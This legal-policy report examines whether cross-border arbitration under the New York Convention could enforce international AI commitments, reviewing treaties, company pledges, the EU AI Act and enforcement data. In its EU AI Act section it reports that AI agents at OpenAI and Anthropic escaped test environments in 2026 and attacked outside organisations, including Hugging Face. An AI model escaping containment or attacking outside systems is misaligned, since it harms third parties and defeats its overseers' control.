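# Could the New York Convention's model of cross-border enforcement secure compliance with international AI commitments?

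## International AI commitments and the steps of enforcement

The New York Convention, a United Nations treaty of 1958, obliges the courts of its member states to enforce the decisions of private arbitrators in other countries and lets them refuse only on a short list of grounds. Companies rely on it when a trading partner loses a case in one country and keeps its money in another. International commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) are now numerous, but few specify any consequence for breaking them, which raises the question of whether they could be enforced in the same way.

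An AI commitment is an undertaking by a state or a developer to limit, test, secure or disclose the development or use of AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of recent proposals for AI treaties, notes that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. A government or company that breaks a promise of that kind may lose some reputation, but generally nobody can get a court order against it.

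### Commitments by states

Whether a commitment is legally binding, and on whom, depends on its form. Under international law, a treaty binds the states that ratify it. A company usually has no duties under a treaty until a state writes them into national law. That law binds everyone within the state's jurisdiction, and the state's regulators and courts enforce it. A contract binds only its parties, but these can be companies, public bodies or governments from different countries. Many AI commitments are political statements that place no legal duty on their signatories.

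Most of what governments have agreed on AI belongs in that last group. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union (EU) affirmed their "common dedication" to international cooperation (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists more activity at the United Nations: a 2021 UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, General Assembly resolutions on military AI, a scientific panel, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that first met in Geneva in July 2026. None of these gives one state a claim it could enforce against another. Talks on autonomous weapons aim at a binding instrument but have not yet produced one.

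The main treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and places its duties on states. Each party must apply it to its own public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty's exemptions matter a good deal for advanced AI. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

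The treaty depends on reporting and persuasion for compliance. Under its closing articles (Council of Europe, 2024), each party sets up its own independent oversight body and reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. Parties in dispute must seek a settlement "through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice". No court has compulsory jurisdiction over them, the treaty sets no penalty, and a party can leave on little more than three months' notice.

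Even these modest arrangements are not yet in operation. By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states.

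### Commitments by companies

Developers have made their own promises, mostly to governments, and most of these are not legally binding. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), American companies pledged, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous behaviour. The companies intended the pledges to last only until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

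Sixteen companies went further at the Seoul summit by signing AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and the UK government had added more organisations to the list by February 2025. Each company committed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If no safeguard could keep the risk below those thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

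That promise is strong on paper, but an outsider would struggle to prove that a company had broken it. The company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assesses whether its own safeguards are good enough. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. The commitments name no body to hear complaints and no penalty. The White House Accord of September 2026, a more recent set of company commitments, is also voluntary.

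### The EU AI Act

Unlike all of these, the EU AI Act is law and has a regulator to enforce it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and AI agents. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the Commission's main powers are to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that these powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. For models already on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land.

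The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission may ask for a model's source code and weights (the trained model's numerical parameters), for access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access the provider's own employees have. It may require the provider to switch off any logging that could reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

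The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider risks a fine if it breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives misleading information, or refuses access to a model. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The first serious test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies got out of test environments. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three outside organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. They had not opened by 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic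 replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both escapes happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers contested the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources, however, said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the most forceful AI law in force does not cover the stage at which both escapes occurred. Drafters of any other AI commitment would also have to decide whether to cover models before release.

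### Four steps from breach to payment

Enforcing a commitment across a border takes four steps. Somebody has to detect the breach, and a body with authority has to rule on it. If the party in breach keeps its assets in another country, a court there has to recognise the ruling, which means accepting it as binding. The last step is execution, which means carrying out the ruling by seizing assets or taking another coercive step. The table applies these steps to three of the instruments above and, for comparison, to an ordinary commercial contract whose parties have agreed to arbitrate.

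| Step | Council of Europe treaty | Seoul company commitments | EU AI Act | Contract with an arbitration clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a breach | National oversight bodies; reports by each state | The companies' own publications | Information requests, model evaluations, whistleblowers | Whatever inspection rights the contract grants |
| Ruling on it | Negotiation, or a method both states choose | Nobody | The Commission, with review by the Court of Justice | An arbitral tribunal |
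| Recognition abroad | No provision | No provision | Member states act on the Commission's request; no general treaty beyond the EU | The New York Convention |
| Execution | No provision | No provision | Collection inside the EU; exclusion from the EU market | National courts under national rules |

Breaches of AI commitments are harder to detect than breaches of most commercial promises. A buyer can see that a cargo of steel never arrived, but a dangerous capability inside a model may show up only under the right test. Scholefield and colleagues describe such tests as an immature science in which rewording a prompt can significantly alter a model's results. According to one argument they report, a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer biology questions well and still be unable to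 help a novice build a weapon. To rule on such evidence, a tribunal would need to know which side bears the burden of proof. Some proposals in their review put it on the developer, who would have to supply positive evidence of safety, and a contract could do the same.

Shortages of money and staff also limit detection. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Office had opened a complaint tool and a secure whistleblower channel. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

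The EU's position at the third step explains much of the interest in arbitration. The Commission can enforce a fine on an American developer with a large European business by pursuing its assets in the member states and threatening its access to customers there. It has little means of collecting from a developer with no assets or customers in Europe, because courts in many countries refuse to collect another government's public penalties, and the 2019 Hague convention on foreign court judgments excludes administrative matters. A private tribunal's decision can be enforced in many more countries than a regulator's.

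### What arbitration adds

In arbitration, the parties agree to let private judges settle their dispute with a binding decision. Suppose a developer in California signs a contract with a European testing institute and promises not to release a model until the institute has evaluated it. Under the contract, any dispute goes to arbitration, with Geneva as the seat. The seat determines which country's law governs the arbitration and which country's courts can annul, or "set aside", the decision. Here that country is Switzerland. The arbitrators may hold their hearings elsewhere.

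The developer releases the model early. The institute brings a claim, and the tribunal issues a binding decision, called an award, that orders the developer to pay $20 million. If the developer does not pay, the institute can take the award to a court in California or in any member state of the Convention where the developer has assets. The court does not rehear the dispute, and it must recognise the award unless one of the Convention's grounds for refusal applies.

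Apart from requiring courts to respect the agreement to arbitrate, the Convention directly governs only this third step. In the example, it did not create the promise or help the institute discover the early release. It also leaves much of the fourth step to national law, including which bank accounts a creditor may seize and whether a foreign state's property is protected from seizure. Courts at least know how to collect a payment like the one in the example. An order to halt a training run would be harder to carry out, because seizing a bank account does not stop the computers.

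Writers on AI governance have done little to develop this model. Scholefield and colleagues organise the proposals in their review around risk thresholds, regulation, types of agreement and five related processes: building scientific consensus, standardisation, auditing, verification and incentives. Arbitration is not among these themes. They recommend a treaty under which a network of public AI safety institutes could pause dangerous development, so public bodies would make the ruling.

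The existing commitments also give the Convention little to enforce. The companies that made the Seoul commitments never agreed to arbitrate. States in the Council of Europe treaty could choose arbitration for a particular dispute, but neither side can force the other into it. A Commission fine is the act of a public authority, and even a willing foreign court cannot treat it as an arbitral award. Anyone who wants to use the Convention to enforce an AI commitment therefore first needs a promise that is precise enough for a tribunal to rule on and is owed to someone who has the right to bring a claim and the developer's written consent to arbitrate.

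## How the New York Convention makes foreign awards enforceable

Before 1958, a company that won an arbitration abroad had to rely on two Geneva treaties. A 1923 protocol covered agreements to arbitrate, and a 1927 convention covered the resulting awards. Both applied only where the parties were subject to the jurisdiction of member states, according to *Court Decisions*, a commentary on the New York Convention's case law. The 1927 treaty also required an award to be "final", which in practice meant the winner had to get a court at the seat of the arbitration to declare the award enforceable, and then ask a court in the debtor's country to do the same. Lawyers call this a double exequatur, and it let the loser stall in both courts.

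The United Nations conference that replaced these treaties met in New York from 20 May to 10 June 1958. Pieter Sanders, a Dutch delegate, recalls its main changes in a foreword to ICCA (2024), a handbook for judges from the International Council for Commercial Arbitration. The delegates dropped the double exequatur by requiring an award to be "binding" rather than "final". They limited the grounds for refusing an award to seven. They also moved the burden of proof to the party resisting enforcement, which matters most when evidence is thin. If nobody can show whether a notice arrived ten years ago, courts now generally resolve the doubt against the debtor.

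### Which awards and agreements count

Article I of the New York Convention (United Nations, *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*, 1958) covers awards made in any country other than the one where the winner seeks enforcement. An award is made in the country where the arbitration has its seat, regardless of the parties' nationality. If two French companies arbitrate in Geneva, their award is therefore foreign in France. The article also covers awards that the enforcing country does not regard as domestic, such as some awards made in its own territory in disputes with a foreign element. States and public bodies can be parties to a Convention award, although the treaty leaves their immunity to other rules.

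The Convention does not define "award". ICCA advises judges to look for a decision that finally settles an issue, through a process the parties agreed to use instead of a court. Mediation and expert determination do not meet that description. Most provisional orders do not meet it either, because the tribunal can reopen them, though some courts have held otherwise.

Both exclusions would affect an AI commitment. A contract might ask a panel of engineers to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Unless the contract also made the engineers arbitrators, their finding would probably be an expert determination, which the Convention does not require foreign courts to enforce. An urgent order to keep a model offline while the case continues might not be enforceable abroad either. That is a serious gap in a safety dispute, because the harm could occur long before the final award.

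Article I allows states to narrow their obligations with two reservations. Under the reciprocity reservation, which about two-thirds of members have made, a state applies the Convention only to awards from other member states. This reservation now has little effect, because UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, lists 172 members and a contract can name a seat of arbitration in any of them. Under the commercial reservation, which about a third of members have made, a state applies the Convention only to disputes that are commercial under its own law. This is a bigger obstacle to enforcing promises about safety.

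Article II, which the delegates added only at the end of the conference, covers the agreement to arbitrate. The agreement must be in writing and concern "a defined legal relationship", so a promise to arbitrate every possible dispute would not qualify. If one party goes to court anyway and the other objects, the court must refer them to arbitration by pausing or dismissing the lawsuit. It may keep the case only if the agreement is "null and void, inoperative or incapable of being performed".

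Careless drafting can trigger that exception. ICCA describes a contract that sent disputes to the "Singapore International Arbitration Institution", though no institution has that name. A federal court in Wisconsin read this as the Singapore International Arbitration Centre and upheld the clause. Belarus's Supreme Court was stricter in 2020 about a clause that could have meant either of two institutions at the same address in Vienna.

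### The duty to enforce

The Convention's central obligation, in Article III, is that each member state "shall recognize arbitral awards as binding and enforce them" under its own rules of procedure. A state may not impose substantially heavier conditions or higher fees than it does for domestic awards. National law decides which court hears the application, how long the winner has to file it and whether the loser can appeal.

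Under Article IV, the winner has to submit only the award and the arbitration agreement, each as an original or a certified copy, with a certified translation if the court works in another language. Most judges apply these requirements leniently. In 1984 a judge in Amsterdam waived the translation because he read English well enough. But in 2009 a court in Argentina rejected a translation because the translator was neither official nor licensed in the province.

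Once the papers are in order, the court must enforce the award unless one of the seven refusal grounds in Article V applies. The debtor has to prove any of the five grounds in Article V(1) that it relies on. The court may itself raise the two in Article V(2), because they protect the public interests of the enforcing country. The real cases in the table come from ICCA.

| Article | Refusal ground | Example |
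|---|---|---|
| V(1)(a) | A party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid | The UK Supreme Court refused an award against Kout Food Group, a Kuwaiti company, because under English law it had never joined the agreement |
| V(1)(b) | The losing party had no proper notice or could not present its case | A Swedish court refused an award because the losing party had only four days' notice of the hearing, in the summer holidays |
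| V(1)(c) | The award decides matters that the parties did not submit to arbitration | Hypothetical: a tribunal with authority over unpaid invoices also rules on who owns a patent |
| V(1)(d) | The tribunal or its procedure departed from what the parties had agreed | An Italian court refused an award by two arbitrators because the contract required three |
| V(1)(e) | The award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has set it aside or suspended it | Hypothetical: a Swiss court annuls a Geneva award before the winner applies to a court in Canada |
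| V(2)(a) | The enforcing country's law reserves the subject for its courts | A Moscow court refused an award against a bankrupt company because Russian law gave such claims to the state courts |
| V(2)(b) | Enforcement would offend the enforcing country's public policy | A Berlin court refused to enforce a penalty for delay that came to 180 percent a year |

A court that finds one of these grounds does not always refuse enforcement. The English text of Article V states that enforcement "may" be refused, and some courts take that as permission to overlook small defects. In 1994, a Hong Kong court enforced an award despite a trivial departure from the parties' agreement on choosing the tribunal.

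### Why the court may not rehear the case

Article V does not allow a court to refuse to enforce an award because the arbitrators got the answer wrong. ICCA tells judges that they may not substitute their own view for the tribunal's, even where the tribunal made an error of fact or law. The parties chose to have arbitrators, rather than a court, make the final decision, and a second hearing would undo that choice. It would also let a debtor with assets in five countries contest the same facts five times, and the courts might reach five different answers.

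French judges applied the public policy exception narrowly in a dispute between two chemical companies, SNF and Cytec. The tribunal found that an exclusive supply contract broke European competition law but still ruled in Cytec's favour. SNF argued that enforcing the award would offend public policy. France's highest civil court held in 2008 that it would intervene only against a "flagrant, effective and concrete" violation.

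If a tribunal decided that a developer had released a model without adequate testing, a court in another country could not call its own experts and reassess the test results. This would spare the claimant a second technical trial. But the award would stand even if it was technically mistaken, so the choice of arbitrators would matter a great deal in a field where the tests are immature. Limited review is also risky when one side has won by fraud, as the company P&ID did against Nigeria.

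Courts may, however, examine afresh whether the debtor ever agreed to arbitrate. In *Dallah v. Pakistan* (2010), the UK Supreme Court held that an English judge must investigate this independently, whatever the arbitrators concluded about their own authority. Two courts can therefore disagree about the same award. For example, an award made in Paris against Kout Food Group arose under a contract governed by English law, but the contract did not specify which law governed its arbitration clause. The UK Supreme Court applied English law and found that Kout had never become a party. French courts applied French law to the same clause, found that Kout was bound, and upheld the award. A contract on AI safety could avoid this particular problem by stating which law governs its arbitration clause.

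Debtors often invoke the public policy exception, but courts seldom accept it. American judges confine it to violations of the country's "most basic notions of morality and justice". But the International Law Association's recommendations, which ICCA treats as a guide to good practice, extend public policy to rules that serve a state's essential political, social or economic interests. AI may well affect such interests. If an award ordered an American developer to show its model weights to foreign inspectors, and export controls forbade the transfer, a US court would have a credible reason to refuse enforcement.

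### Annulment at the seat and withdrawal from the treaty

When a court outside the seat refuses enforcement, its decision has effect only in its own country, and the winner can try again wherever else the debtor has assets. Annulment at the seat does more damage because it gives the courts of every other member state a ground for refusal. Article VII still lets the winner rely on national rules that are more generous than the Convention, and French courts use it to enforce awards annulled at the seat. According to ICCA, courts in the United States, England and the Netherlands have also sometimes enforced annulled awards. The seat should therefore be chosen as carefully as the wording of the commitment, so that a developer cannot have an award annulled by a court that its own government controls.

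Article VI allows a court asked to enforce an award to wait for the outcome of a pending annulment case and to order the debtor to provide security in the meantime, such as a bank guarantee. Judges consider how long the annulment case will take, how likely it is to succeed, and whether the debtor might move its assets. The English Court of Appeal held in 1993 that if an award is plainly valid, the court should order either immediate enforcement or substantial security.

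A state can leave the Convention under Article XIII by written notice, which takes effect after a year. The treaty continues to apply to any award whose enforcement proceedings began before then. A government that withdrew to shield a national AI company from an award would therefore still leave the claimant up to a year to file. The country's other businesses would also lose their treaty right to enforce awards abroad.

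### Awards that order conduct

Most commercial awards are for money, but enforcing a safety commitment will often require an order to do something or to stop doing it. The New York Convention is not limited to payments, as Article III refers simply to "arbitral awards". The ICSID Convention, the treaty behind the World Bank's investment tribunals, is narrower. *Court Decisions* points out that it obliges states to enforce only the "pecuniary obligations" in an award. ICCA also counts as awards some decisions that order no payment, such as a ruling on liability that leaves damages for later.

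An award could therefore direct a developer to admit inspectors, or to keep a model off the market until an institute has tested it. Recognising such an award is easier than carrying it out, which depends on the powers national law gives the court against a party that disobeys. An American judge can turn the award into a court order and, if the company defies it, hold the company in contempt and fine it for each day of defiance. Judges may be more reluctant to supervise a long and technical programme of safety work than to forbid a single release on a stated date. The developer's promise should therefore describe an act that a non-specialist could confirm was or was not done.

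The contract could also fix a sum for each day of breach, which would turn part of the problem back into collecting an ordinary debt. The Berlin court rejected a penalty of 0.5 percent a day, and a sum large enough to deter a leading AI company might meet the same objection. But in 2005 another German court, in Celle, enforced a Russian award despite the buyer's complaint that the contractual penalty was disproportionate.

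### From the tribunal to the bank account

In many countries, a treaty has no effect in court until the legislature passes a law to implement it. The United States implemented the Convention through Chapter 2 of the Federal Arbitration Act. Section 202, which ICCA reproduces, applies the Convention to agreements and awards that arise from a legal relationship "considered as commercial". Other sections give federal courts jurisdiction over these cases and require them to confirm an award if a party applies within three years, unless one of the Convention's grounds for refusal applies.

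Section 202 also excludes relationships entirely between American citizens, unless there is a reasonable link with another country, such as property or performance abroad. A company counts as American if it is incorporated in the United States or has its principal place of business there. A mutual safety pledge between two developers in San Francisco would normally fall outside the Convention, even if they chose Geneva as the seat of arbitration. Adding a foreign testing institute as a party would probably bring the pledge under the Convention.

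Suppose a Danish manufacturer delivers $3 million worth of pumps to a Mexican mining company, which does not pay. The contract provides for arbitration in Paris.

1. The mining company sues in Mexico, alleging that the pumps are faulty. The manufacturer points to the arbitration clause, and the Mexican court refers the parties to arbitration under Article II.
2. Three arbitrators hear both sides. They find that the pumps worked and order the mining company to pay the price, with interest and costs.
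3. The mining company still refuses to pay. The manufacturer learns that it keeps $5 million in a bank in New York, and applies to the federal court there with the award and the contract. France is a member state and a sale of pumps is plainly commercial, so neither American reservation stands in the way.
4. The mining company argues again that the pumps were faulty. The judge will not hear this, because it concerns the merits. The company also asks the judge to wait while it seeks annulment in Paris. Under Article VI the judge may agree, and may require it to put up security.
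5. The Paris court rejects the challenge. The New York court confirms the award, which now has the force of an American judgment.
6. New York's ordinary rules on debt collection take over. The manufacturer has the bank freeze the account, and an enforcement officer collects the money from the bank.

The Convention does not help the manufacturer find the account or settle whether the award can be enforced if the account belongs to a subsidiary. As *Court Decisions* explains, a court must look to other law to decide whether an award against one company can be enforced against the property of another in the same group. Large AI developers also operate through groups of companies, so it would matter which company had signed the commitment.

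### The commercial reservation and promises about safety

The United States, China and India have all made the commercial reservation, according to UNCITRAL's status table. So have seven of the 27 EU members: Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Greece, Hungary, Poland and Romania. The other 20 apply the Convention without it, as do the United Kingdom and Japan. A state can later withdraw the reservation, as France did in 1989 and Slovenia in 2008, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

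The commercial reservation began as a concession to legal systems that keep commercial law separate from the rest of private law. *Court Decisions* recounts that delegates in 1958 believed some of those countries could not otherwise join. Courts have since tended to read "commercial" broadly, and the reservation has caused little trouble in business disputes. It can matter more when a government is involved. India, for example, has relied on its reservation to resist an award to investors in the satellite company Devas.

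Whether an AI commitment counts as "commercial" would depend largely on the relationship in which the developer made the promise. Many countries have based their arbitration laws on a UNCITRAL model that defines the term broadly, listing examples such as services, consulting, licensing, investment and insurance. The Californian developer's promise to the European testing institute, for example, would be part of a contract for services. The same promise could appear in a cloud computing contract or an insurance policy. Courts in most countries would probably regard any of these as commercial.

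A promise to a foreign government to protect the public from dangerous AI is harder to classify as commercial, because no one is buying or selling anything and the duty resembles regulation. A promise between two states to limit the training of powerful models would be even less commercial. The parties could declare their relationship commercial in the contract, and a court might give that some weight, but under the reservation it must apply its own country's law to decide whether the relationship is commercial.

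A claimant seeking money can sometimes avoid the problem by seeking enforcement in a country that has not made the reservation. Ireland is an obvious candidate because many American technology companies run their European business from there, though the money there may belong to a subsidiary that never signed the contract. A claimant who wants an order to halt a training run or withhold a model has less choice, because the court needs power over the people and computers involved. For most leading developers, these are in the United States or China, and both countries have made the reservation.

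## How well the Convention works between companies, and why

The New York Convention's record mostly concerns companies seeking money from each other. *How Important is State Enforcement for Trade?* (Leeson, 2008) reports that states and state bodies made up only 5 percent of the parties to arbitrations in 2000 at the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), the largest arbitration institution. Because most arbitration is private, nobody has a full count of how many awards losers pay. Researchers have instead surveyed lawyers, counted court rulings and looked for effects on trade and investment.

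Membership is easier to measure. Six countries joined in 1959, the Convention's first year in force, and by Leeson's count 109 had joined by 1999. Linklaters' *Table of parties to the Convention* lists 172 members as of July 2023, the same number as today. It also lists 82 members with the reciprocity reservation, which is just under half, while other accounts put the share at two-thirds. But even long membership, such as Russia's since 1960, is little guide to how a country's judges behave.

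### Voluntary payment

White & Case and Queen Mary University of London's *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025) is based on 2,402 questionnaires, collected in late 2024 from people who use arbitration, and interviews with 117 people. About 87 percent of respondents preferred arbitration for cross-border disputes, either alone or alongside methods such as mediation, down from 90 percent in the 2021 survey and 97 percent in the 2018 survey. Interviewees liked arbitration's flexibility and expertise, but they most valued being able to enforce awards around the world.

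The researchers also asked how often losing parties pay voluntarily. The table gives the answers as percentages of respondents.

| Losing party | Never or rarely | Sometimes | Often or almost always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company or individual | 16 | 44 | 40 |
| State or state body, outside the World Bank's ICSID system | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| State, in an ICSID case | 26 | 40 | 34 |
| Any party, where the award records a settlement | 8 | 20 | 71 |

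These answers suggest much less compliance than the ICC's own estimate, cited by Leeson, that losers comply voluntarily with 90 percent of its awards. A lawyer who had seen nine in ten losers pay would presumably have answered "almost always", but only 8 percent of respondents gave that answer for private debtors.

Neither figure is very reliable. The ICC's estimate is more than 25 years old and comes from an institution that sells arbitration. The survey measured impressions, and some interviewees admitted answering from perception rather than experience. White & Case and Queen Mary University of London think the true rate of payment may be higher. Three-quarters of their respondents were lawyers in private practice, arbitrators or staff of arbitral institutions. Only 7 percent were in-house lawyers at companies, whose employers pay and collect awards. Companies that had given up on arbitration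 probably did not answer. It seems safe to conclude that private losers often pay without a court order and that states do so somewhat less often, but not to put a number on either.

### Court rulings in China and Russia

Court records give firmer numbers. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards in China Between 2012-2022* covers 203 rulings from two legal databases. In the 193 cases with a usable outcome, Chinese courts enforced 91 percent of the awards in full and 2 percent in part, and refused 7 percent.

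Other counts of refusals by Chinese courts differ. Mondaq's *Practical Aspects of Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* gives 43 refusals in 243 cases (18 percent) between 2001 and 2022. *An Empirical Study on Recognition and Enforcement* lists only 37 refusals between 2001 and 2021, although it also includes awards from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Chinese courts enforce most of the foreign awards that reach them, but the refusal rate could be one in fourteen or one in six, depending on the period and the database.

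In Russia, the national arbitration association examined 472 applications from 2008 to 2017. Courts granted 378, refused 45 and left 49 undecided, mostly for procedural reasons, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Statistical Analysis of the Application of the New York Convention in Russia*. They granted 89 percent of the applications they decided, but enforced only 58 percent of the €8.2 billion that applicants sought. A few very large failures could account for the gap, but it should worry anyone with a large claim. About half of the awards were for less than €50,000, and Ukrainian and Belarusian companies had won nearly two-thirds of them.

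Studies of this kind miss every award that the loser paid without a court case, which makes the Convention look less effective than it is. They also miss winners who never applied for enforcement because they expected a refusal or could find no assets, which makes it look more effective. They count court orders rather than payments, so an applicant recorded as successful may have collected nothing.

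The figures also offer almost no evidence of how courts would treat an award that ordered an AI developer to withhold a model or admit inspectors, because 202 of the 203 applications in China sought execution against property.

### Effects on trade and investment

If companies can enforce contracts abroad more easily, they should trade and invest more. Economists look for this effect with a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and other factors such as a shared language. They then check whether members of the Convention trade more than the model predicts.

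Leeson applied this method to 157 countries from 1950 to 1999. In the main estimate, trade was 38 percent higher when both countries were members (0.325 on a logarithmic scale). When only one was a member, the increase was 15 percent. Membership on both sides had about the same effect as a common language and a far smaller effect than a regional trade agreement, which raised trade by 164 percent.

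That result reversed when Leeson allowed for changes in each country's circumstances from decade to decade. The estimated effect was then about 23 percent less trade between members. The adjustment matters because a country might join the Convention in the same decade as it opens its economy, and the whole increase in trade would otherwise be attributed to the Convention. One explanation for the negative estimate is that countries join when their trade is doing badly. In six of the eight periods Leeson examined, countries that traded less relative to the size of their economies were more likely to join, though the link was not always statistically significant.

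*Trade law and trade flows* (Gil-Pareja, Llorca-Vivero and Paniagua, 2020) used data from 1948 to 2013 and stricter controls, and found no statistically significant effect on average. In its preferred version, which lets the effect vary with the gap in income per head between the two countries, membership raised trade by 19 percent between countries with equal incomes. The benefit shrinks as the gap grows, and the estimates imply that it disappears once one country is about four times as rich as the other. The paper also ran the same test on a Hague convention about serving legal documents abroad, which many of the same countries had joined, and found no significant effect. The result for the New York Convention therefore probably does not just reflect a general habit of joining treaties.

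The estimate for investment is larger but weaker. Myburgh and Paniagua (2016), in *Does International Commercial Arbitration Promote Foreign Direct Investment?*, found that investment flows between two members were 77 percent higher than between two non-members. The underlying estimates were significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard. Only 2 percent of the observations involved two non-members, so the comparison depends on a very small group of countries.

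This evidence makes a moderate economic benefit plausible, but nobody has established its size. The Convention could work in the disputes it covers and still have only a small effect on trade, because few transactions end in a dispute and exporters can protect themselves in other ways, such as by asking for payment in advance.

### Why it works

Two senior arbitration lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright (2018) credit the Convention's success to its simple procedure, its short list of refusal grounds and its nearly global membership. Other common explanations, for which the evidence is uneven, are that the parties consented in advance, that companies hold assets in many countries, and that the losing company wants to keep trading.

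There is strong evidence that the Convention depends on **prior consent**. The second part of Kluwer Arbitration Blog's study of China attributes nine of the 14 outright refusals to the lack of a valid arbitration agreement. In some of these cases, the signer had no authority to bind the company, or the company had signed a different version of the contract. Consent is also easy to obtain in trade. An estimated 80 to 90 percent of international contracts have an arbitration clause, and companies sign them without knowing which side will be the claimant. A developer making a safety commitment, by contrast, would know that it was almost certain to be the defendant.

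Russia's experience is close to an experiment on narrow review. In 2013 its highest commercial court issued guidance on the public policy exception, and Russian courts accepted no public policy objections for the next few years. Courts then began accepting them again. In 2017 the enforcement rate fell to 77 percent, from an average of 92 percent over the previous four years, and public policy accounted for 86 percent of refusals, according to Spiegelberger (2018). The Convention's text did not change during this period. Russia's worsening relations with the West may also have influenced its judges, but the fall in refusals came soon after the guidance.

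The argument that **attachable assets** help explain compliance rests more on logic than on data. An order against a company with nothing to seize is worth little, and a multinational has assets that can be seized in many countries. The survey offers some indirect support, because state immunity protects much government property and respondents thought states paid less readily than companies. But the difference was only seven percentage points, and neither the Chinese nor the Russian study recorded what the debtors owned.

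Economists disagree about how much the Convention relies on good national courts. Leeson found that richer pairs of countries, which tend to have better courts, gained slightly more trade from membership. Myburgh and Paniagua found that investment rose more where the host country's legal institutions were weak. Both could be right, because arbitration lets an investor avoid a bad local court when the dispute is heard, but the winner still needs a competent court somewhere to collect the money. The Convention could use courts that states already paid for and judges who knew how to collect debts. A treaty that needed a new international court would have been much harder to start.

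A company that ignores an award may also lose **future business**. This motive is hard to separate from fear of the courts. As Leeson points out, losers may pay "voluntarily" only because they know a court would make them. Trade between strangers was large before most countries joined the Convention, which suggests that concern for reputation explains much of the compliance. But reputation is not always enough. At least 30 of the awards in the Chinese study came from the International Cotton Association, whose merchants trade with each other repeatedly, and the winners still had to go to court.

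The last explanation is **reciprocal benefit**. A government that enforces awards against its own companies gains for its other companies the right to enforce awards abroad. The growth in membership fits this explanation, as does the possibility that countries join to revive their trade. The Convention has no court or committee to discipline a state whose judges misapply it, so a government that stops valuing this benefit has little other reason to comply.

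### Politics, delay and cost

Russia's courts show how quickly that can happen. In March 2022 the government put the states that had imposed sanctions over Ukraine, including the United States, the United Kingdom and all EU members, on a list of "unfriendly" states. Applications to enforce foreign awards and court judgments fell from a combined 120 in 2021 to 41 in 2025, according to CIS Arbitration Forum's *Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards and Judgments in Russia After 2022* (2026). In rare cases the courts still enforce awards from unfriendly states, often when the winner is Russian.

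In July 2024, a dispute over an ordinary sale of goods reached Russia's Supreme Court. A German buyer had won damages from a Russian seller before arbitrators from Ukraine, the United Kingdom and Denmark, and the lower courts had enforced the award. Morgan Lewis' *Russia Limits Enforcement of International Arbitration Awards Rendered by Unfriendly Arbitrators* (2024) explains that the Supreme Court sent the case back partly because it doubted that arbitrators from "unfriendly" states could be impartial. On that reasoning, a court can refuse to enforce an award because of the arbitrators' nationality.

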